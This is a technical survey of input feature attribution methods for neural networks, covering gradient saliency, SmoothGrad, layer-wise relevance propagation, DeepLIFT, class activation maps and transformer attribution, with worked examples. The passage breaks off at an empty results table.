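# Input feature attribution for neural networks: the main methods, their limits, and reinforcement learning

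## What an attribution is and what it takes for granted

Input feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a laboratory measurement) a numerical score for how much that part contributed to the output. If a network labels a photograph "bird", an attribution scores every pixel, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the photograph, called a saliency map.

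Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing such scores since 2010. Developers use these methods to debug models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests that they could show doctors which part of a scan led a network to predict a disease. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists newer uses, including studying how a molecule's structure affects its activity and weakening the shortcuts that COVID-19 detectors learn. The survey opens with a photograph of a bird and the saliency maps that nine popular methods produce for it, which differ a good deal. Some of that disagreement may come from bad methods, but a lot of it arises because the question they try to answer is vaguer than it looks.

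### The network as a fixed function

Researchers built most of these methods for supervised networks, which learn from examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs or patient records with diagnoses. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the answers well. The weights then stay fixed, and the trained network is a function that takes the d numbers describing an input and returns one number for each possible class. For a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, d is 150,528.

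The function is a long chain of simple steps. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A popular choice for the inner layers is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These nonlinear functions make attribution hard. Berzal (2025) points out in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* that without them, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear layer. In a linear model, each feature adds its weight times its value to the output, so that product is the obvious score.

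Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide a small window, often three pixels by three, across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a map of where a small pattern occurs. Pooling steps between the layers shrink these maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. After enough pooling, according to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), only a list of numbers without positions remains, so a dog gets the label "dog" wherever it stands in the picture. For the same reason, the output doesn't show where in the picture the evidence was.

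The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input feature. Each slope is how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. Training uses slopes for the weights, while attribution methods keep the weights fixed and use slopes for the inputs. A ReLU has slope 1 when its sum is positive and slope 0 when it is negative, so small changes to an input can leave a network's output unchanged even when that output is far from the output for a blank image.

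### The definition

Recent surveys define attribution almost exactly as Sundararajan and colleagues did. Let F be a function that turns d features into one number, x an input, and x′ a baseline, which is a second input that represents the absence of any signal. An attribution of F at x relative to x′ is a vector (a1, …, ad) in which ai is the contribution of feature xi to F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people who blame something for an outcome compare that outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that thing. Most methods also aim for completeness, which means that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

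This definition requires little. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives its most general form, defining a baseline attribution method as any function that takes an input, a baseline and a model and returns one number per feature. A function that always returned zero for every feature would qualify. The definition depends on the word "contribution" but leaves it undefined.

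The user also has to choose a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they chose an input of all zeros because that is the images' background. DNA has no blank letter, so they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

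Choosing a baseline is harder for photographs, because black can be part of what matters in them. Many methods give a score of zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value, so a black baseline gives the fur of a black cat a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues regarded a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Their objection seems right for photographs, though it hardly applies to the digits, where zero is the background.

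### How should the credit be split?

Two features are enough to show the difficulty. Let

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2),

with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). One can picture an alarm with two smoke detectors that reaches full volume once their readings add up to 1. The function is also a real network, if a tiny one, with a single hidden neuron: 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Shrikumar and colleagues drew this network to show how several methods go wrong.

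The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so there is a rise of 1 to account for. Either feature alone is enough to produce this rise, since f(2, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 1.

Giving the two features equal credit seems fair, since either is enough on its own. But the first is twice as large as the second, which is some reason to give it more. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so in a sense neither made a difference, yet scoring both zero would leave the whole rise unexplained. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

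Sundararajan and colleagues observe that attribution is mathematically the same as cost sharing, a problem in economics where participants in a joint project divide the bill according to what each of them demanded. For a function related to the example above, the smaller of two features, they compared two well-founded methods that divide the credit differently, and they conceded that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". The example above is small enough to try every method on, but there is no single answer that every method must give.

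### Causes in the world and steps inside the network

An attribution score concerns one output of one model. Suppose a network predicts lung cancer from patient records that include whether the patient has yellow-stained fingers. Smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, so a good network may well rely on the stains, and a correct attribution will then give them a high score. Removing the stains would lower the network's prediction but not the patient's risk.

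Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers make this mistake, for example by calling one feature more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They argue that no standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data were generated.

They also object to an interpretation that stays closer to the model, that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by the feature's score. In the alarm example, if the two scores add up to 1, at least one of them is positive, yet raising either reading from (2, 1) doesn't change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalizes this to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores). A positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature raises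 the output, and a zero score does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

An attribution also leaves out how the network gets from input to output. We could also build the alarm as x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which gives the same output as the original for every input. At (2, 1) the hidden neuron in the original version is off. In the rebuilt version it has a value of 2, which is subtracted from the sum of 3 to give 1. Explaining the mechanism would therefore require a different description for each version. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that the attributions should still be identical, because dividing credit among inputs doesn't depend on the wiring, and they criticise some methods that work backwards through the layers for not meeting this requirement.

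*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution by what they score. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, and data attribution scores the examples in the training set. Component attribution scores neurons, layers or larger circuits inside the network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can follow. All three rely on the same few techniques, such as changing something and measuring the effect, or taking gradients. Their formulas therefore look alike, so it is easy to mistake a heatmap of the input for a description of the network's reasoning.

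### Five assumptions

The definition treats a network as taking one input and producing one output, with the output as the thing to explain. This view makes at least five assumptions, which are easy to miss because it fits image classifiers so naturally.

1. One scalar output of a fixed function is what needs explaining. Even a classifier offers several candidates. A patch of a photograph that lowers the logit for "dog" raises the probability of "cat", and it may do so without affecting the logit for "cat" at all. It would then earn credit in an attribution of the probability and none in an attribution of the logit. Sarpong and Commey put the exact output in the first item of their checklist for authors. Large language models make the trouble worse, since an answer may run to hundreds of words and the same prompt can produce a different answer next time.

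2. The input splits into features that one can vary separately. Somebody has to decide whether a feature is a pixel or a patch, a word or a piece of a word, and scores computed at one grain are not directly comparable with scores computed at another. Features also move together. A bank's records may hold a customer's age and years in the current job, and changing only one of them soon produces a 25-year-old with thirty years of service. The training data contain nobody like that. For such an off-distribution input the network still returns a number, but the number is extrapolation.

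3. A feature can meaningfully be absent. An ordinary network needs a value in every position, so anyone who wants to remove a feature must put something in its place. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common replacements: a fixed baseline value, values drawn from a reference set without regard to the features that remain, and values that fit the features that remain. With correlated features the choice can decide the result. Imagine a network that outputs x1 and ignores x2, where x2 is always a copy of x1 in the data. If x1 is missing and its replacement takes no account of x2, then knowing x2 makes no difference to the output, and x2 earns nothing. If the replacement has to fit x2, then x2 settles the output and earns credit, although the network never uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe this as a choice between being true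 to the model, which ignores x2, and being true to the data, in which x2 is informative. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and in their two real cases, credit risk and biological discovery, a different one did better each time.

4. The distribution of inputs does not depend on the model's outputs. Labelling one photograph "cat" has no influence on what the next photograph shows. The standard statistical justification for training makes a related assumption, that every example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and Berzal warns that this does not always hold in practice. Attribution depends on a fixed distribution whenever somebody averages over typical inputs or dismisses an input as unusual. A language model already strains the assumption, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

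5. Nothing that matters happens after the output. With a photograph the label is the end of the story, and it is right or wrong. A steering command is good or bad because of where the car is ten seconds later, and a heatmap that explains the angle of the wheel leaves that out. In reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it observes next and aim at rewards that come later, consequences of this kind are the whole point.

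Even when all five assumptions hold, other choices remain, and Sarpong and Commey classify the methods by five such choices. The characteristic function assigns an output to every subset of known features, and so defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The baseline is the point of comparison, and the path is the route from baseline to input along which some methods add up gradients. The perturbation distribution determines which altered versions of the input count as nearby. The conservation rule determines what quantity a method preserves as it passes credit back through the layers. Every method involves at least one of these choices, and Sarpong and Commey want authors to report theirs along with the heatmap.

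## Gradient saliency maps and their variants, 2010 to 2017

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature. A feature with a steep gradient gets a high score because a small change in it would change the output a lot, and a feature with a gradient of zero scores zero.

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) proposed the gradient as a general way to explain single decisions. For a model that gives the probability p(x) of one of two classes, the "explanation vector" at an input is the gradient of p there. A positive entry means that raising that feature slightly would raise the probability.

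Their main test used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that predicted from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. They didn't use neural networks. They computed explanation vectors for 4,512 compounds and ranked the substructures by average slope. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures promote mutations, and nine of the ten came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five known to have the opposite effect had a mean rank of 138, almost at the bottom.

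Steroids showed the value of explaining each compound separately. Epoxides, a kind of small ring, make most compounds more likely to cause mutations, but not steroids. The slope for epoxides was just below zero for almost all the steroids that contained them and positive for almost all the other compounds that did.

### From slopes to a picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to the pixels of photographs. Near a given image I₀, they approximated the logit S_c of class c by a linear function:

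S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

They then treated the size of each entry of w as the importance of the corresponding pixel, as in a linear model. A single backward pass computes every entry of w. They took the gradient of the logit rather than the probability so that the other classes' scores would not affect the map.

A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so w holds three slopes per pixel. To get one map, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three and ignored the sign:

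M_ij = max over the three colours k of |w_ijk|.

Slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 thus become a score of 0.5. The map shows which pixels the logit is sensitive to, but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also got clearer maps of photographs by dropping the sign. They suggested that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give slopes of opposite sign, although both images belong to the class "ball".

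Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate objects by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a system has to name an object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They had trained their network on image labels alone, without any boxes. For each of the network's five most likely classes, they computed a map and took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program then used the colours of these samples to divide the image into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

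This method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which did learn from object locations, had 29.9%, but the team's own entry from the year before, which also learned from them, had 50.0%. The maps clearly contain information about where objects are, although the colour segmentation also helped to locate them. But a network may rely on something other than the object. If it recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail this test.

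### Gradient times input

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, and the gradient supplies only the weight. An obvious fix is to multiply the two:

score of feature i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. For a linear model, the estimate is exact and completeness holds. For a neural network, its accuracy depends on how nearly constant the gradient stays between the input and zero.

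That assumption can fail badly. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10). When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the score jumps from 0 to 10.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

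### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Two other methods from these years change how the backward pass treats ReLUs, so they no longer compute a true gradient.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to see which pattern in an image excites a particular neuron in an inner layer. The deconvnet sets the other activations in that layer to zero and then runs the layers backwards. It undoes each pooling step by putting each value back where the maximum was on the forward pass, then applies a ReLU to the signal, followed by flipped copies of the network's own filters. Zeiler and Fergus used the ReLU because forward activations are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either. They also checked some of the pictures by covering parts of the image with a grey square. Simonyan and colleagues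 showed that the procedure matches the gradient except at the ReLUs.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without pooling. The deconvnet relies on positions recorded during max pooling, and without them it failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. They proposed guided backpropagation instead, which passes a signal back through a ReLU only where both the deconvnet and the gradient would pass it.

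Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. The rules are:

- The plain gradient passes R on if z is positive.
- Deconvolution passes R on if R is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on if both are positive.

Otherwise the signal becomes zero. A small function shows the difference:

F = 2·ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x2) + 4·ReLU(x3 − 2), at the input (1, 1, 1).

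| Feature | z | R | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The second feature lowers the output, and only the gradient shows this. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the other two methods' inability to show negative influence a clear drawback. Deconvolution also gives x3 its highest score, although x3's ReLU is off, so a small change to x3 would not change the output.

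The modified rules can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the alarm with two smoke detectors, min(1, x1 + x2), can be built in two ways, which we compare at the input (2, 1). If we build it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the signal passed back to the hidden neuron is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block it and give (0, 0). If we build it as x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), they again block a signal of −1 at the hidden neuron, but the direct connections from the inputs to the output give scores of (1, 1). The plain gradient is (0, 0) for both versions.

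Guided backpropagation became popular anyway because its maps are crisp. But crispness is weak evidence that a map explains the network's decision. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) cites a later proof that both modified rules partly recover the input image, regardless of that decision.

### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs are much less crisp. The bright pixels roughly follow the object, but specks are scattered over the whole picture. A few gradient values are so large that the map can look almost entirely black unless one caps them, for example at the 99th percentile.

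The network might really depend on the scattered pixels that the specks mark. Smilkov and colleagues thought it more likely that the slopes fluctuate so quickly that their values at any one point mean little. In a ReLU network, the slopes jump whenever a neuron switches on or off. As evidence, they moved a photograph a tiny distance towards a noisy copy that people can't tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for the pixel they tracked changed a lot. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) supports this explanation. It found that the slopes of plain ReLU networks look more like white noise as the networks get deeper, and that residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers, suffer much less from this.

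SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × the sum of M(x + ε) over n random draws of ε,

where each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They got the best maps with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye, on a few example images, because nobody knew what the correct maps were. They also looked through a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they allowed that SmoothGrad might work for some other reason than the one they proposed.

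Averaging the slopes with their signs gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the input. This is why the map is smoother, but it is also a reason to doubt that the map explains the original network.

Kim and colleagues said that nobody had rigorously tested the explanations for the noise. They replaced the same corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random pixels and trained a network on the altered images. The corner was useless for the task, yet the saliency maps were not zero there. They concluded that such maps can be "untruthful" and attributed the noise to irrelevant features passing through the network's ReLUs. I think the experiment shows only that the network responds to useless pixels, because the gradient is the true slope of the output.

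The dispute over noise in gradient maps has continued. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, treat the finest detail in these maps as an artifact and report that filtering it out consistently improves gradient-based methods. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and that smoothing an explanation by substituting a simpler model makes it less faithful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model, but uses SmoothGrad. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses SmoothGrad, with 20 noisy copies per input.

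SmoothGrad also adds noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces this to noisy copies of the image whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. Another option is to change how the network is trained. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, makes the maps sparser and more stable when the input changes. But adversarial training can also make the maps change when the prediction stays the same and the logits barely move.

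### Saturation

A second problem is that the gradient can be zero at an input that has raised the output, even in a network with one neuron. At (2, 1) the alarm is well past the point of full volume, so the function is flat there and the gradient is (0, 0). Gradient times input is (2 × 0, 1 × 0) = (0, 0). The output has risen by 1 from the baseline, but neither method assigns any of that rise to either detector.

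This is called saturation. A feature has already had its full effect on the output, so changing it slightly makes no difference. The score of (0, 0) correctly describes the effect of a small change, but it doesn't explain why the alarm is sounding.

SmoothGrad hardly helps. It averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input, and the slopes are 1 when the readings add up to less than 1 and 0 otherwise, so each detector's score is the share of copies with a sum below 1. With σ = 0.4, which is 20% of a range from 0 to 2, this happens in about one of every 5,000 copies, so each detector scores about 0.0002. Even with σ = 1, each scores about 0.08.

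Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed a version of the problem. In their example, one class sits between two clusters of the other, and the gradient at its centre is zero because the probability of that class peaks there. They suggested using second derivatives to find the direction that matters, but acknowledged that this fails where the function is completely flat.

Large networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of photographs from zero to the original level and recorded the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the output had flattened by a fifth of full brightness. This happened even when the final score was well below 1, so the ceiling on probabilities cannot be the whole cause. The paper hypothesizes that the gradients for important features shrink during training, once the network has learned those features well.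 If so, gradients would be least informative about the features the network has learned best.

Shrikumar and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a network trained to detect whether a simulated DNA sequence contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a sequence that contained both, gradient times input missed GATA. They proposed comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input, because that difference can be large even where the gradient is zero.

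## Passing relevance back through the layers, and class activation maps, 2015 to 2026

Gradients can miss features whose effect has saturated. Another group of methods divides the network's output value among the input features. They give each neuron in the last layer before the output a share of that value, then divide each share among the neurons in the layer below, and repeat this until they reach the input.

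### Sharing out the output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the first well-known method of this kind, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A neuron's relevance is its share of the output f(x). The output neuron's relevance is f(x), and the relevances in every lower layer should also add up to f(x).

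Many attributions satisfy this conservation law, and some of them are useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of splitting a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The shares add up correctly, but they all have the same sign, so no feature can count as evidence against the prediction.

Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to its sum. Neuron i, with activation x_i, adds z_ij = x_i × w_ij to the sum z_j of neuron j, and gets back

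R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

A neuron's total relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the neurons it feeds. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. Some relevance also goes to the bias, the constant in each neuron's sum, and doesn't reach the input.

If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The ε-rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

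R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j)) × R_j.

Take a layer of two neurons without biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2), F = 2h1 + 4h2.

At the input (2, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and F is 10, so the neurons' relevances are 6 and 4. In h1, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 1, so h1 passes 4 to x1 and 2 to x2. In h2, x1 contributes 4 and x2 contributes −3, which sum to 1. With ε at zero, h2 passes 4 × 4 = 16 to x1 and 4 × (−3) = −12 to x2. The scores are 20 for x1 and −10 for x2.

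With ε = 1 in this layer, the denominators grow from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2. The scores shrink to 11 and −4.5, and 3.5 of the original 10 disappears. Most of the change comes from h2, where the terms nearly cancel.

Other rules favour positive terms. Bach and colleagues' αβ-rule divides relevance among positive and negative terms separately, with weights the user chooses. For any neuron whose sum is positive, the later γ-rule multiplies each positive term by 1 + γ.

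| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε close to 0 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| ε = 1 | 11 | −4.5 | 6.5 |
| γ = 1 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 10 |
| Positive terms only (very large γ) | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Setting x2 to zero would raise F from 10 to 20, so x2 lowers the output. The last rule gives x2 a positive score even though the rule satisfies conservation.

Bach and colleagues mostly judged their heatmaps by eye. In one case they knew roughly what to expect, because they had trained a classifier (not a neural network) to detect polygons in images that also contained circles. Pixels near polygons scored above zero, pixels near circles scored slightly below, and empty areas scored about zero. In photographs, blue sky seemed to count in favour of "airplane", while the planes' tails consistently scored below zero.

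LRP with the ε-rule doesn't solve the saturation problem. In the alarm 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at (2, 1), the hidden neuron is off, so the whole output of 1 comes from the output bias. Both detectors get an attribution of zero, as they do with gradient times input.

### Differences from a baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the input and on a baseline and records how much each neuron's activity differs between the two. The contributions it assigns to the input features must add up to the difference in the output, a property also called completeness.

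The method uses multipliers, each of which is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it. A multiplier therefore resembles a slope measured over a large step instead of a tiny one. As with slopes, one multiplies them along each path through the network and adds the results, which takes a single backward pass. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a nonlinear function with one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input.

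For the alarm, the two runs give:

| Quantity | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (2, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−3) = 1/3, although its slope at this input is zero. The multiplier is −1 from each detector to z and from h to the output, so each detector's overall multiplier is (−1) × 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. The detectors' readings differ from the baseline by 2 and 1, so their scores are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1.

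The rebuilt alarm, x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), gives the same scores. But not every version does. As long as neither reading is negative, one can also build the alarm as

1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − x1) − x2).

Both ReLUs now have a multiplier of 1/2. The first reading passes through both and the second through only one, so the scores are 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 and 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The alarm gives the same output as before for every pair of readings, but the credit is divided differently. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this dependence on wiring.

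The Rescale rule also works poorly when inputs cancel inside a neuron. A network can compute the smaller of two features as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (2, 1), the Rescale rule gives all the credit to x2, the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because the result depends on both features. Their alternative, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input. It measures the effect of adding each part alone and of adding it after the other part, then averages the two effects. In this example, each feature gets 1/2.

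On simulated DNA sequences that contained two patterns, the Rescale rule, like gradient times input, occasionally missed one. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that these methods are more similar than they look. Each one multiplies the weights along every path through the network, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the input or by its difference from the baseline. They differ in the factor they use at each nonlinear function f. Below, z is the function's input, and z′ and x′ are the values on the baseline.

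| Method | Factor at f | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slope of f at z | x |
| LRP with the ε-rule | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) | x − x′ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the same as the slope. LRP therefore equals gradient times input if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs and every layer uses the ε-rule with a negligible ε. For example, the gradient of the two-neuron layer at (2, 1) is (10, −10), and multiplying by the input gives (20, −10) again.

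Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence for networks without biases, but the proof doesn't need that condition. The condition matters for DeepLIFT, which gives the same scores as the other two methods if the network has no biases and the baseline is zero. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output can't level off on the way from zero to the input. The alarm's output levels off because of its bias, and there LRP gives (0, 0) but DeepLIFT gives (2/3, 1/3).

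LRP can fail with other nonlinear functions. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so f(z)/z becomes huge as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule produced no meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

The equivalence also helps explain why practitioners use different rules at different depths. Using the ε-rule throughout a deep ReLU network just gives gradient times input, which gets noisier as the signal passes through more layers. The γ-rule reduces this noise by damping the terms that cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues had a similar reason for using RevealCancel near the output and the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers near the input. These convolutional layers detect small patterns, and the input to a detector that doesn't fire may be only noise.

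Combining propagation rules gives cleaner maps but also gives the user more settings to adjust. A user who adjusts them until the map looks right has learned less about the network than it seems.

### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping, or CAM, also avoids the noise, by stopping at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks that average each map, or channel, A_k of the last convolutional layer over all positions. The logit for a class is then a weighted sum of these averages, with weights w_k.

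Because averaging and weighting can happen in either order, one can apply the weights first:

CAM at a position = the sum over k of w_k × A_k at that position.

The average of this map is the logit minus any bias term. CAM therefore splits that value exactly among the positions of the last layer, and it keeps negative contributions.

Zhou and colleagues tested class activation mapping on the 2014 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network had an error rate of 37.1% without training on any bounding boxes, close to the 34.2% of a network that did train on them. Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps had done worse in the 2013 challenge, though with a different network.

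The drawback is that most networks don't end this way, so using CAM means changing them and training them again. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed this restriction by getting the weights from gradients. The weight of a channel is the average slope of the class's logit S with respect to that channel:

α_k = the average over all positions of ∂S/∂A_k,

Grad-CAM = ReLU(the sum over k of α_k × A_k).

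In a network built for CAM, the slope at every position of channel k is w_k divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM on a different scale, except that its final ReLU removes the negative values, so the user sees which regions raised the logit but not which ones lowered it.

In other networks the slope varies across the image, and averaging it can hide a channel that matters. For example, a channel might be active only at the top left, with a slope of +1 there, −1 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere. The average slope is zero, so the channel disappears from the map even though raising its activity at the top left would raise the logit.

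The maps are also coarse. For a photograph 224 pixels on a side, the last convolutional layer often has 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 positions, so each position corresponds to a square 16 or 32 pixels wide. Stretching the map over the photograph gives a smooth blob, which may be enough to tell a dog from the sofa it is lying on, but not to show whether the network relied on the dog's eye or its ear. The blob's edges are only approximate, because each position also responds to pixels outside its square.

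Selvaraju and colleagues restored fine detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the combination, like guided backpropagation itself, fails to show negative influence.

### What had to change for transformers

Most large language models, and many image models, are now transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a measure of how much the first should draw on the second. Softmax turns these measures into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values.

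These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and the older rules handle such products badly. For example, if the product of 3 and 4 has a relevance of 12, the ε-rule would pass 12 to each factor, doubling the total. Ancona and colleagues had already found that DeepLIFT lost completeness in recurrent networks that multiply signals together.

Early users of LRP on transformers worked around parts of the problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used relevance to rank attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, but did not trace it back to the input words. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's numbers, as the main reasons for unreliable explanations. Its method treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants. This makes the method stable, but no relevance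 reaches the queries and keys, so the scores don't reflect why the model attended to one token rather than another.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out a rule for each step:

- For a product of two factors, each factor gets half. In the example above, 3 and 4 get 6 each.
- For LayerNorm, relevance passes through unchanged. The standard linear approximation would lose over 99% of it to a bias term.
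- For softmax, input i gets x_i × (R_i − s_i × the sum of all R_j), where s_i is its softmax output. A bias term absorbs the rest.

The softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax produces equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input. Forcing the relevance to add up can also make the scores extremely large. On a question about Mount Everest, their scores stayed between −4 and 4, while two stricter rules produced scores as large as 10^15.

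However, this rule also has the saturation problem. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, s_i for that token is close to 1 and the bracket is close to zero, so hardly any relevance flows back to the query and key that produced that weight.

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing tokens with a baseline value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so higher is better. Attention rollout, a competing method, combines the attention weights of all layers, and the version below also weights them by gradients.

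| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
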